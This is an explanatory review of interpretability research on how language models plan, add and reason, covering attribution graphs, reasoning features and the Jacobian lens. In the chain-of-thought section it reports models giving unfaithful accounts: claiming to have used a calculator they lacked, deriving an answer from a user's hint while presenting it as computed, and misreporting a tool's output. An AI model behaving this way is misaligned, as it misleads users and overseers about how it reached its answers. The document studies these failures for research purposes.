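Hanna and Ameisen (2026) define planning by these two effects in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. A model plans a word if its representation of the word causes it both to write that word later and to write earlier words that prepare for it. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", an "Austin" feature active at "Texas" might meet the first condition, but it probably fails the second, because "is" would come next whatever the capital was.

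One study tested Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where a model that will write "accountant" needs "an" instead of "a". Only the largest model reliably chose "an". Setting the features for the planned word to zero made "an" less likely in sentences a model had got right. Multiplying them by five made "an" more likely in sentences a model had got wrong, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. So these mid-sized models seem to have the beginnings of the same mechanism.

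Couplets were harder. The larger Qwen3 models completed more than half of 985 couplets with a rhyme and often identified the rhyme in advance, but seldom wrote the line to lead up to it. *What's the plan?* (2026) likewise found that planning was weaker in smaller models, though even the smallest model tested showed signs of it.

Researchers can sometimes predict a model's upcoming rhyme from its activity at a position that has no influence on the rhyme. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) therefore calls a position a causally active planning site only if replacing the activity there with activity from a run with a different rhyme redirects the output towards that rhyme.

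Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a much more capable model, includes a readout that doesn't meet this standard. Anthropic trained a version of the model to describe activity in words and gave it the activity at the line break in the carrot couplet. The description predicted a punchline about a rabbit. But a children's verse about a carrot could suggest a rabbit to almost any reader, so the readout doesn't show that the model used this prediction to write the next line.

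Jacopin's *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) repeated the position test on four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters, using publicly available transcoders. In all seven combinations of model, transcoder and rhyme, the intervention worked at only one position, as it had in Claude, but that position was at or next to the end of the prompt, just before the rhyme. Intervening at the line break had no effect. The intervention raised the new word's probability enough to change the text in only two combinations.

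Jacopin also steered at the line break while the models composed a whole line. The added word became the first word of the line in 703 of 720 samples, and the rhyme stayed the same.

Jacopin had picked features whose output vectors promote rhyming words, so a plan held in other features could have been missed. A final test therefore used no features. Jacopin replaced a model's entire state at the line break, in every layer, with the state from a poem with a different rhyme. This changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. In these small models, the line break therefore seems to have little or no influence on the rhyme. Jacopin presents this as a limit on how widely the Claude result applies, not a refutation of it.

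### Adding 36 and 59

Given "calc: 36+59=", Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "95". The graph has two main routes that work in parallel:

- One estimates the size of the answer. Features for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 lead to a feature for sums near 92.
- The other finds the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a "6 + 9" feature, which leads to a feature for sums ending in 5.

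The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so together the two routes give the right answer without a separate step for carrying the 1.

The "6 + 9" feature works like an entry in a memorised addition table. The model needs this intermediate step because a single feature can't recognise a sum directly from the two numbers. Suppose a feature receives *u*(*a*) from the first number and *v*(*b*) from the second, and is active when the total is greater than its threshold *θ*. Let *s*(*a*, *b*) = *u*(*a*) + *v*(*b*) − *θ*, so that the feature is active when *s* is positive. Then

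*s*(1, 4) + *s*(2, 3) = *s*(1, 3) + *s*(2, 4)

because both sides contain the same terms. A feature for "the sum is 5" has to be active on 1 + 4 and on 2 + 3, which makes the left side positive. At least one term on the right must then be positive too, so the feature is also active on 1 + 3 or on 2 + 4, although neither equals 5. The model avoids this problem by recognising particular pairs first and then grouping the pairs that give the same result.

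To test the two routes, the researchers reversed the sign of the activations in one group of features at a time. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 weakened the whole last-digit route but left the estimate near 92 mostly intact.

| Features suppressed | Answer if the model added the remaining digit to itself | Actual answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 95 |
| "Ends in 6" | 98, because 9 + 9 = 18 | 98 |
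| "Ends in 9" | 92, because 6 + 6 = 12 | 91 |

Both interventions changed the last digit of the answer and left the tens digit alone, which supports the claim that the routes are largely separate. The experiments don't show what rule the model follows when one of the digits is missing. Adding the remaining digit to itself would explain the answer of 98 when the model loses the 6, but the same rule would give 92 when it loses the 9, and the answer was 91.

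Lindsey and colleagues ran a better test of the "6 + 9" feature on a text with no visible sum, a list of references. The feature was also active there, where the model was about to predict the publication year of a paper in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's founding was 1959, and 1959 + 36 = 1995. When they replaced the feature with one for "9 + 9", the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, which has the same last digit as 9 + 9. This is good evidence that the feature performs a step of addition in more than one kind of text.

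When the researchers asked the model how it had reached 95, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. This is a correct way to add 36 and 59, but not the method the model had used. The graph for its answer in that conversation had the same kinds of features as the graph for the bare sum. The researchers' explanation is that the model learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but develops its own way of adding.

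Nikankin and colleagues had already reached a similar view of arithmetic in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024). They attributed correct answers to a "bag of heuristics", a large set of neurons that each respond to a simple pattern, such as results within a certain range or numbers with a certain last digit. Each neuron raises the scores of answers that fit its pattern, and the right answer fits the most patterns.

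*Addition in Four Movements* (2025) contrasts this view with evidence that models use more systematic methods. Some researchers have found attention heads that pass on a carried digit. Others propose that models place numbers along a helix and add them as if turning the hand of a clock. On a dial with ten hours, for example, moving the hand forward nine hours from 6 brings it to 5.

The two views are more similar than they sound, because a ten-hour clock and a table of last digits give the same digit. But Anthropic's researchers also found features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that the clock doesn't explain, such as one for sums that begin with 9.

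Later work on Meta's Llama 3 models supports the idea of simple, separate parts, though not always the same ones. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) describes separate circuits for the ones, tens and hundreds digits in the 8-billion-parameter model, which is closer to school addition than Claude's rough estimate is. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) found that heuristic neurons in three Llama 3 models mostly kept the same role whether a problem was in symbols, words or code, though less consistently for division.

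### Working backwards from a hint

The account of carrying the 1 came after the answer. Reasoning written before the answer, known as a chain of thought, can influence the answer because it becomes part of the model's input. Lindsey and colleagues compared such reasoning with the pathways that produced it.

When the model needed the square root of 0.64, the graph contained a step for the square root of 64, so the written reasoning matched the computation. When it needed the cosine of 23,423, which it can't calculate directly, it wrote that it had used a calculator, although it had no access to one. The graph showed no sign of a real calculation, but the researchers acknowledge their method could have missed one.

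They then added a hint to the cosine problem, which also required multiplying the cosine by 5. In the hint, the user claimed to have worked out by hand that the answer was 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8 and that multiplying by 5 gave 4. In the graph, however, the user's 4 and the coming multiplication by 5 led to 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8, the cosine value needed for the user to be right.

A reader with a calculator might not have noticed. The cosine of 23,423 radians is about 0.755, which rounds to 0.8.

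Suppressing the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5" moved the model's response away from 0.8. The researchers also ran a test that needs no access to the model's internals: when they changed the answer the user suggested, the written calculation consistently ended at the new suggestion. In the square-root problem, the model always reached the correct answer whatever the user suggested, despite some second-guessing.

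These results support the claim that the model derived 0.8 from the user's answer, and that its written steps reverse the order of the computation. Changing the hint is enough to show that the answer depends on it, and the graph shows how. The graph doesn't show why the model used the hint. That may depend on where the attention heads attended, which these graphs leave out.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) cites this case alongside evidence from tests that look only at what models write. In one, researchers suggested an answer in the prompt and asked the model to justify its choice. Models usually chose that answer and gave reasons for it, but almost never mentioned that the hint had influenced them, even though they would often have answered differently without it. *Lie to Me* (2026) tests this with six kinds of hint, including a professor's opinion, an answer the model supposedly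 gave earlier, and an answer key obtained without permission.

However, *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a model's written reasoning can be faithful even if it leaves out a hint. For example, a hint might lead a model to consider an argument that it then states accurately and relies on. A model can also mention a hint while checking its answer without having used the hint to reach that answer.

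*Thought Branches* (2025) investigates where a hint takes effect by having the model continue its reasoning many times from different points. This method can distinguish a hint that slightly biases many steps from one that changes a single step near the beginning or end. The cosine case is more serious than an omission because the model presented a number derived from the hint as the result of a calculation.

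### How often the method works

Lindsey and colleagues report that they gained satisfying insight from their graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they say this is hard to quantify. They published successful cases, which they call a biased sample. Even these explanations rely on partial graphs and simplified diagrams. In 2025, understanding the circuits for a prompt of only tens of words took Anthropic a few hours of human effort.

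The cases therefore show that certain mechanisms exist in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but not how common they are. Tidy mechanisms are easier to recognise than messy ones, so the model may process the unexplained prompts in less orderly ways. However, the researchers tried to choose their cases before running the interventions. If they succeeded, they didn't pick cases because the interventions had worked.

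### A wrong answer learned in training

Anthropic also used attribution graphs to investigate Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it in February 2026. During training, the model sometimes switched back and forth between two answers, a behavior Anthropic calls "answer thrashing". In one geometry problem, it repeatedly calculated that the area of a triangle was 24 but then wrote 48, and at one point it wrote that a demon had possessed it.

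The answer key used in training was wrong, so the model had received a higher reward for answering 48. An attribution graph linked the "48" in its response to a "say 48" feature that was already active while the model was reading the problem. This suggests that a memorised answer was competing with a correct calculation, like the shortcut and the two-step route in the Dallas example. But Anthropic's account relies on the graph and a verbal readout of the model's activity, and describes no experiment in which researchers switched the feature off, so the evidence that the feature caused the answer is weaker than in the Dallas example.

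In another case, a tool returned 492 for a maths problem whose answer is 491, and Claude Opus 4.6 reported that the tool had returned 491. Features related to deception were active, so the researchers investigated whether the model was deliberately misleading the user. The graph suggested instead that the model had worked out 491 while reading the question, before it called the tool, and that this result outweighed the tool's 492.

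Deception features became active only after the model had written 491, so they don't explain why it wrote that number. The researchers concluded that the model recognised the discrepancy at that point and represented its own report as misleading.

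## Why strong activity alone does not show reasoning

People often argue for the last of the four claims by noting that a certain feature is active when models reason, and concluding that a model is reasoning whenever that feature is active. Neuroscientists have long argued the same way about brain scans. Poldrack (2006), in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, calls this reverse inference because it runs backwards from the activity to the process. In one of Poldrack's examples, researchers scanned rats and found more activity in the striatum, a region linked to reward, when the rats nursed their pups than when they received cocaine. They concluded that nursing was more rewarding, but this doesn't follow, because the striatum may be active for other reasons too.

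### Base rates and false alarms

Bayes' rule gives the probability that a passage involves reasoning, given that the feature is active on it:

*P*(reasoning | active) = *P*(active | reasoning) × *P*(reasoning) / *P*(active)

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 passages, 100 involve reasoning. A feature is active on 90% of those 100 and on 5% of the other 900.

| How often the feature is active on other text | Active, with reasoning | Active, without reasoning | Probability of reasoning if active |
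|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90 | 45 | 90/135 = 67% |
| 30% | 90 | 270 | 90/360 = 25% |

In the second row, the feature also responds to wording found in both reasoning and other text, such as "let's break this down". It still activates just as reliably on reasoning passages, but three out of four of its activations are now on text without reasoning.

Poldrack accepts that reverse inference can be informative if the region is selective, meaning that it is active much more often with the process than without it. To measure the selectivity of Broca's area, which many researchers associate with language, Poldrack searched a database of 3,222 experimental comparisons. The area was active in 19% of the language comparisons and 8% of the others. Activity there would therefore raise a starting probability of language processing of 50% to 69%. Activity in a much smaller, more selective part of the area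 would raise it to about 82%.

Researchers can measure selectivity far more easily in a language model, because they can run it on as much text as they like. Deciding which passages count as reasoning is harder. Most studies sort passages by the kind of text, such as worked solutions and ordinary web pages, rather than by what the model did with them. A model can process a worked solution without working anything out, and it can combine two facts in one step, as Claude did with Dallas and Texas, on a prompt with no written reasoning.

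### Looking for reasoning features

Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, searched for reasoning features in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning. They chose ten words, such as "perhaps" or "alternatively", that are much more common in R1's reasoning than in plain solutions to the same problems. They then scored the 65,536 features of a sparse autoencoder by how much of their activity fell within a few tokens of these words, favouring features that responded to many of the ten. After inspecting the top 200 by hand, they judged that 46 matched uncertainty, exploration or reflection.

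The researchers also had evidence from interventions. Amplifying one feature raised the model's score on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition maths problems, from 16 (53.3%) to 20 (66.7%). Six of the features they report improved scores on all three tests, and five of those six also made the reasoning longer. But the researchers had chosen most of these features for doing best in a first trial on one of the three tests. In that trial, only nine of the 46 features tried raised accuracy by half a point or more.

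The comparison with the original Llama model is harder to dismiss. When both models read the same reasoning text, only 4% of the 46 features appeared in the original model, compared with 51 to 60% in the reasoning model. A feature that only detected the word "wait" should have appeared in both. The comparison isn't quite even, because the autoencoders for the reasoning model had an extra round of training.

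Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, studied similar models without a sparse autoencoder. They had GPT-4o give the sentences in the models' reasoning labels such as "backtracking", for places where a model drops its current approach. In a riddle about something that has cities but no houses, for example, GPT-4o gave this label to a sentence that begins with "Wait" and suggests that the thing might only display cities. They took the model's average activity around such sentences and subtracted its overall average. On 50 new tasks, adding the resulting vector to the residual stream produced more backtracking, and subtracting it produced less.

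This supports the third claim, that changing the activity changes the output. It supports the fourth less well, because the measured outcome is again a label given to text, and a model can write "Wait" more often without reconsidering anything. Venhoff and colleagues also acknowledge that GPT-4o sometimes mislabelled sentences.

### Inserting the words without the reasoning

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested features that researchers would normally select by comparing reasoning with other text. They required a genuine reasoning feature to meet three criteria:

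- It is reliably active on text that involves reasoning and much less active on other text.
- It stays inactive on text that only contains phrases common in reasoning, such as "therefore".
- It stays active when someone rewrites the reasoning in different words without changing the logic.

To find candidate features, the researchers ran models on written reasoning and on general web text, and recorded each feature's highest activation in each passage. They ranked the features by Cohen's *d*, the difference between a feature's averages on the two kinds of text divided by the typical spread, and kept the top 100 for each combination of model, layer and dataset. The average *d* of these candidates ranged from 0.68 to 1.04 in the main experiments, so the features did separate the two kinds of text.

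The researchers then took the few tokens that most strongly activated each candidate and inserted them into the web text. In the 14 main combinations, this significantly raised the activation of 45 to 90% of the candidates, depending on the combination. Including eight more combinations, with other models or other ways of ranking features, widened the range to 43–96%.

These percentages include effects as small as *d* = 0.2, and the researchers classified each feature by whichever way of inserting tokens worked best. The share with large effects (*d* of at least 0.8) was 23 to 66% in the main combinations and at most 8% in two older Gemma models. So a few words strongly activated many of the candidates, but in some models most candidates needed more than that.

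When a candidate feature didn't respond to inserted tokens, the researchers had Gemini 3 Pro look for two kinds of counterexample. The first was a passage that contained no reasoning but raised the feature above half of its highest activation on the reasoning samples. Gemini wrote these passages to fit its guess about what the feature detected. The second was a paraphrase of one of the reasoning passages that had activated the feature most, if the paraphrase activated it at less than a twentieth of that maximum. Many features responded to openings such as "I need to figure out" or to formal phrases such as "We are given".

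None of the 248 features in the main experiments passed. The test is demanding because Gemini had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples and also made the final classification. It would help to know how many features with uncontroversial labels, such as the Golden Gate Bridge feature, would pass it.

The result also doesn't settle whether the earlier findings hold. Ma and colleagues included the autoencoder that Galichin and colleagues had trained, but they selected features from it by a different rule, so they did not test the 46 features as a group. They cite Venhoff and colleagues as an example of the approach they criticise, but that study used average differences in activity, not sparse features.

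### Steering in the opposite direction

Ma and colleagues also amplified three of their candidates in a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, at the same relative strength Galichin and colleagues used.

| Feature | AIME 2024 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 26.7% | 37.9% |
| 1053 | 20.0% | 13.6% |
| 0 | 10.0% | 20.2% |
| 578 | 26.7% | 33.3% |

The paper's abstract describes these changes as minimal, but steering two of the three features lowered accuracy a lot. GPQA's science questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%. Scores of 13.6% and 20.2% are below that, which suggests that steering had damaged the model's ability to give a usable answer. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of what the features do at normal strength.

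Gains from steering are also ambiguous, because a feature could trigger more reasoning without carrying out any of it. Ma and colleagues point out that simple changes to the wording and length of a model's output can improve scores on steering tests. For example, amplifying a "wait" feature might make the model write "wait", and the model might then check its work because checking usually follows that word.

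### Why a sparse code favours the wording

Ma and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect features that track wording. They model a passage of reasoning as the sum of two parts:

activity = *a* × cue + *b* × variation

The cue is a single direction that is the same in every passage, such as one for "wait". The variation is everything else about the reasoning, which differs from passage to passage and is spread over many directions. Under the usual penalty on activity, the best sparse code reduces the strength along each direction by a fixed amount and drops any direction weaker than that amount.

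If *a* and *b* are both 1 and the fixed amount is 0.2, the code keeps the cue at a strength of 0.8. When the variation is spread over 4 directions, each has a typical strength of 0.5, and the code keeps about half of the variation, measured by squared length. When it is spread over 100 directions, each has a typical strength of 0.1, and the code keeps about 1%. By the theorem, the share kept shrinks exponentially as the number of directions grows. A search for features that separate reasoning from other text will therefore tend to find the cue, even if the model's activity contains much more.

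The researchers present this as motivation for their experiments, not as a description of how real autoencoders train. They add that their results don't rule out features that mix wording with reasoning, or reasoning that is spread over many features. *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (2026) tries to capture more of the variation by encoding whole reasoning steps instead of single tokens. Its features can be used to predict whether a step is correct, but this is still a correlation.

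A model could also reason without a feature for reasoning in general. In the Dallas case, the evidence for a two-step inference came from swapping Texas for California, not from a feature for reasoning. An intermediate result such as "Texas" may occupy a few directions, and sparse coding may capture it well even if it fails to capture "reasoning".

### Information that is present but unused

A feature can accurately represent something relevant to the task and still play no part in the answer. In *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, Cacioli (2026) looked for cases of this in how models handle the size of numbers. Cacioli ran Llama-3-8B-Instruct on sentences containing 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 and compared the vectors the model produced. In the later layers, the distances between vectors closely followed the ratios between the numbers, so 10 and 20 were about as far apart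 as 100 and 200. This pattern was clearest at layer 23 of 32.

Cacioli then asked the model which of two quantities was larger, such as "three dozen" or "twenty-eight", and shifted the model's activity along the direction that represented size. The table compares how this shift and an equal shift in a random direction affected the answer.

| Model | Layer | Effect relative to a random direction |
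|---|---|---|
| Llama | 5 (early) | 4.07 |
| Llama | 23 (clearest pattern) | 1.22 |
| Mistral | 13 (early) | 2.85 |
| Mistral | 22 (clearest pattern) | 2.29 |

In Llama, number size was easiest to read at layer 23, but that layer was a poor place to change the answer. If earlier layers have already made the comparison, a change at layer 23 comes too late to affect it. The information there may serve another purpose, such as predicting later words.

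The evidence is only suggestive. Even at layer 5, the shift changed the answer's probability by only 2.8 percentage points on average, and the contrast between layers was much smaller in Mistral. Cacioli planned the comparison of layers beforehand, but only as an exploratory analysis. He switched to these questions after the original ones proved too easy for a shift to change the answers. With only 26 numbers and 4,096 coordinates, many directions would have fitted the data perfectly. Cacioli also notes that later layers might use number size in a way that a shift along one direction can't reveal.

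The same models had equally clear patterns for durations and distances, but they did no better than chance when asked which of two was longer. Here, too, there is a simpler explanation than the models failing to use information they had. The questions mixed units, such as days and years, and the models represented "120 seconds" and "2 minutes" quite differently.

Backtracking is a cleaner example. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* used a method similar to that of Venhoff and colleagues and found a direction present in both base models and the reasoning models made from them. Adding it causes backtracking only in the reasoning models. The study suggests that the base model already represents some related concept, and that only the reasoning model has learned to backtrack in response to it. A display of the base model's activity could therefore show this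 direction lit up even though the model never backtracks.

### Activity as a measure of effort

Some researchers measure how much a model's internal activity changes and treat this as a sign of how hard the model is thinking. In *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) count "deep-thinking tokens". They apply the model's final output step to the residual stream after every layer, which gives a provisional prediction for the next token at each depth. A token counts as deep-thinking if this prediction first comes close to the final one in the last 15% of the network. In GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI with 36 layers, this means layer 31 or later.

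Words such as "and" and "is" often settled early, while answers and tokens after "+" or "=" settled late. In one example, the answer "13" settled earlier when the model repeated it, as one would expect if there was less left to work out.

The researchers sampled 25 answers to each question from eight versions of reasoning models, on four sets of maths and science questions. For each of the 32 pairings of model and question set, they sorted the answers into five groups by their share of deep-thinking tokens and measured how this share correlated with accuracy across the groups. The correlation averaged 0.687 and was negative in only two pairings. Accuracy's correlation with answer length in tokens averaged −0.594, so longer answers tended to be wrong more often.

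A high correlation between five group averages can overstate how much the measure reveals about a single answer. If the groups had accuracies of 50, 51, 52, 53 and 54%, the correlation could be 1, yet knowing an answer's group would barely help predict whether it was right.

The measure does have a practical use. Chen and colleagues generated 48 answers per question, kept the half with the highest share of deep-thinking tokens, and took a majority vote. This vote matched or beat a vote among all 48 on every test they report, with about half the computation, because they could discard weak candidates after 50 tokens.

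It is also doubtful that the measure captures effort. On AIME 2025, ranking answers by their first 50 tokens worked about as well as ranking them by the whole text, which averaged about 6,400 tokens, so the ranking detects something present before the model has written most of the text. That may be a promising start, or a style of writing that tends to go with correct answers.

Greater effort also does not imply greater accuracy, since people usually take longer over hard problems and still get more of them wrong. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) describes earlier work by de Varda and colleagues, who found that the number of tokens DeepSeek-R1 wrote tracked human reaction times across seven kinds of reasoning task. Token count can therefore be a reasonable sign of difficulty even though higher counts go with lower accuracy. The 2026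 paper treats this match as an observed pattern, without claiming that people and models use the same mechanism, and notes that critics dispute whether written reasoning is a valid measure of effort.

Different measures of depth also give different results. *Do Agents Think Deeper?* (2026) compared the layer at which a model mostly stops changing the direction of its residual stream with the layer at which its provisional prediction settles. In one model, the first was about 40% of the way through the network and the second over 90%. In *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (2026), the share of tokens that settled in the last quarter of the layers ranged from 33% in Llama-3.1-8B to 85% in gpt-oss-20B. The models may differ only in how early they put their predictions into a form that the output step can read, so these figures do not show that gpt-oss-20B does more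 than twice as much reasoning.

Chen and colleagues chose not to alter the models' internal activity, so their results show that late revisions predict accuracy, but not whether they cause it. Researchers could test for a mechanism by blocking the late revisions on some tokens and checking whether the model makes the errors expected from losing a particular step.

### What would support a claim of reasoning

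In an invented example, a model is told that Tom has 3 boxes of 12 eggs and uses 5 eggs, and it correctly answers that 31 are left. A researcher finds that a feature for "36" is active before the answer and claims that the model multiplied 3 by 12 and then subtracted 5. Four kinds of test would give better evidence about this claim than the feature's activity alone.

- **Swap the intermediate result.** If the researcher replaces "36" with "48", the answer should become 43. As with the California swap, mere damage to the model would be unlikely to produce this particular answer.
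- **Reword the problem.** The feature should still be active, and the swap should still work, if the text says "three cartons with a dozen eggs in each". Many of the features that Ma and colleagues tested failed when the wording changed.
- **Try new combinations.** With 7 trays of 13 eggs and 9 broken ones, the same parts should produce 91 and then 82. The more unusual the numbers, the less likely it is that the model remembers the whole problem from training.
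- **Rule out a shortcut.** The researcher should suppress "36" without putting anything in its place. If the model still answers 31, it has another route to the answer, such as memory, or other parts have taken over.

The tests work best together. As in the Dallas case, a swap that works only at high strength doesn't show how much of the original answer came through the intermediate result. Success on new problems makes memorisation unlikely, but doesn't show which steps the model took. As with attribution graphs, the researcher should write down predictions before running the tests.

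No single test shows when a computation becomes reasoning. A model might pass a test on small numbers and fail it on large ones, in which case the claim that it reasons holds only for the small ones. "On these prompts, the model computes the number of eggs and then subtracts from it" is a more useful conclusion than "the model reasons", because other researchers can use it to predict what will happen when they change the prompt.

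### Whether linked heuristics count

Even if a model passed all four tests, some people would deny that it was reasoning. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, it combined a rough estimate of the sum with something like a memorised table entry for 6 + 9. On one view, these are useful tricks, whereas reasoning would mean applying a rule that works for any numbers. On this view, a model that relies on tricks will fail on problems the tricks don't cover.

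The opposing view is that the model produced intermediate results and combined them into an answer, which is all that reasoning requires. People who add on paper also use memorised sums of single digits. The "6 + 9" feature served the same function when the model was predicting the year of a journal volume, so it wasn't limited to one kind of question.

*Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* relates its findings to an older version of this dispute. In 1988 Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that thought has to combine symbols according to their structure, since anyone who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John". Smolensky replied that year that a network could behave in this orderly way without containing explicit symbols, and that rules would then describe its behaviour only approximately.

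Part of the disagreement is about how to use the word "reasoning", which no experiment can settle. But the two sides also expect different results on unfamiliar problems, and experiments can test that. For example, a system that only looks up sums in a table of all 10,000 pairs of numbers below 100 can't add three-digit numbers, while one that has a table of the 100 sums of two digits and can carry the 1 can add numbers of any length. Both rely largely on memorised sums, so finding such sums in a model doesn't show which kind of system it is. Researchers also have to find out how the model combines them, and whether this still works on pairs of numbers that weren't in its training data.

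## A small part of the activity on which reasoning depends

In a July 2026 paper from Anthropic, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues found that silent multi-step reasoning in Claude models depends on a component with less than a tenth of the variance in the residual stream. This suggests that the amount of activity in a part of a model may not show how much that part contributes to reasoning. The title refers to a theory from neuroscience, in which information becomes available for speech and deliberate thought by entering a small shared channel that many parts of the brain can read. They take no position on whether models have subjective experience.

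### The Jacobian lens

The researchers' tool, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, turns the residual stream at any layer into a ranked list of words that the model is disposed to say, either next or later in the text. To build it, they calculated how a small change in the residual stream at one position would change the final residual stream at that position and every later one. They then averaged the results over 1,000 passages of 128 tokens each:

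*J*ₗ = average of ∂*h*(final, *t*′) / ∂*h*(*l*, *t*), over passages and over positions *t* and *t*′ ≥ *t*

Here *h*(*l*, *t*) is the residual stream at layer *l* and position *t*. Gradient attribution uses slopes of the same kind, but for one prompt at a time. To read a vector *h* from layer *l*, the lens skips all the remaining layers and applies *J*ₗ instead, followed by the model's usual last steps:

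lens(*h*) = softmax(*W* · norm(*J*ₗ*h*))

*W* holds the output vector of every token, norm is the final rescaling, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

The older logit lens, which Chen and colleagues used to find when a prediction settles, leaves out *J*ₗ and so assumes that a direction means the same thing at every layer. Suppose the output vectors are (1, 0) for "spider" and (0, 1) for "eight", and a middle layer holds (0, 2). The logit lens gives "eight". But if later layers swap the two numbers on average, *J*ₗ turns (0, 2) into (2, 0), and the J-lens gives "spider".

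On one prompt that Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes with "red", the J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successive layers. The logit lens showed "Mars" and "red" in the later layers, but only fragments such as "vah" before that. The J-lens also found more of the known intermediate steps than the logit lens on all six sets of test prompts, though only modestly more for two-step factual questions. It was worse than the logit lens at predicting the next token at most layers, which fits its purpose of showing the steps that lead to an answer.

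Averaging favours consistent effects over large ones. If a direction raises the score for "spider" by 3 on one passage and lowers it by 3 on another, its average effect is zero, whereas a direction that raises the score by 1 on both has an average effect of 1. In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) derive the related result that the lens favours "coherent" features, which behave like the directions in which a small disturbance grows most over a limited number of steps. They take no position on whether such features form a workspace.

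### The J-space and its share of the variance

Each token in the vocabulary has its own J-lens vector at each layer. There are more of these vectors than the residual stream has dimensions, so combinations of them can describe almost any activity. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of sums of a few J-lens vectors, usually at most 25, each with a positive coefficient. The J-space component of an activation is the sum closest to it, and the remainder is what is left after subtracting that sum. The J-space has no neurons of its own, because the same neurons also carry the remainder.

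According to Anthropic's summary for general readers, the J-space accounts for "less than a tenth of the overall activity". The paper gives a more specific figure, the share of variance explained by about 25 J-lens vectors minus the share explained by the same number of random vectors. This difference never exceeded 10% at the five layers the researchers measured.

Variance depends on squared length, so a component with 10% of the variance can be about a third as long as the whole vector (√0.1 = 0.32). The J-space component is therefore small but not negligible, and its share of the variance doesn't measure its share of the model's computation.

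### Swapping an unspoken step

To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model must identify the spider without naming it. The J-lens showed "spider" in the middle layers. The researchers measured how much of the "spider" and "ant" vectors the activity contained, then swapped the two amounts at every position and left everything else unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

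The researchers repeated this on 50 two-step questions, choosing the replacement at random from the same category. The answer that fitted the replacement ranked first in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier than swapping the answer, by about 17% of the network's depth. This suggests that the model used the concept before it had the answer, and that the "ant" vector didn't work only because it already contained some of the answer "6".

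A further experiment compared the J-space component with the remainder. The researchers first built a representation of each intermediate concept without using the lens. They averaged the model's activity over prompts that implied the concept, say China, in different ways, and subtracted the average for all the concepts. The J-space component typically explained only 10 to 15% of the variance in these representations. They then swapped the J-space component and the remainder separately on 90 questions.

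| What the researchers swapped | Answers that changed as predicted |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors for the two concepts | 60% |
| J-space component | 61% |
| Remainder | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's J-space activity held at its normal values | 6% |

The larger part had the smaller effect, and most of that effect disappeared when the concept could not re-enter the J-space. In a similar test of what the model reports, swapping the J-space component put the new word among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder. The researchers made every change the same size, so the difference can't be due to one change being stronger than the other.

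The most convincing single case is the arithmetic problem (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. Sonnet 4.5's J-space contained 21, then 42, then 49. When the researchers replaced 42 with 63, the model's top answer became 70 (63 + 7). When they replaced 21 with 63 instead, it became 133 (63 × 2 + 7). The answer depended on which step 63 replaced, as expected if later parts of the model carry out the rest of the calculation.

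### Removing the J-space

The researchers also suppressed the J-space as a whole. They removed the activity along the ten most active J-lens vectors at each position, over a range of layers. They spared the vectors for words the model was about to say, to avoid blocking the answer. Removal over the widest range of layers reduced accuracy on the two-step questions from nearly perfect to nearly zero.

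Predictions of ordinary text changed much less. Those that did change often depended on something the model had inferred from context, such as the nationality of the botanist behind a species name. The model remained fluent but produced a more generic continuation.

On a set of fourteen tasks, Sonnet 4.5 did about as well as before at five:

- multiple-choice questions;
- finding the odd one out;
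- extracting answers from a passage;
- judging whether a text is positive or negative;
- judging whether a sentence is acceptable.

It did much worse than the smaller Haiku 4.5 on seven other tasks: two-step questions, analogies, trivia, translation, summaries, sonnets and decoding a simple cipher.

These results don't neatly separate reasoning from everything else. In the five tasks where performance held up, the model chooses a label or an answer already in its prompt, while in the other seven it has to produce one. J-lens vectors represent words the model is disposed to say, so removing them might mainly damage its ability to produce answers.

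The results on the last two tasks are evidence against this explanation. Both tasks used the same school maths problems, and the model did much better when it wrote out its steps than when it answered directly, even though writing them out takes far more words. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the written steps replaced the intermediate results the model would otherwise have held in the J-space. Still, the drop in trivia and translation suggests that the J-space supports more than multi-step reasoning.

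### One fact, used in two ways

The researchers gave the model a Spanish passage that never named the language, then replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space at the question's tokens.

| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
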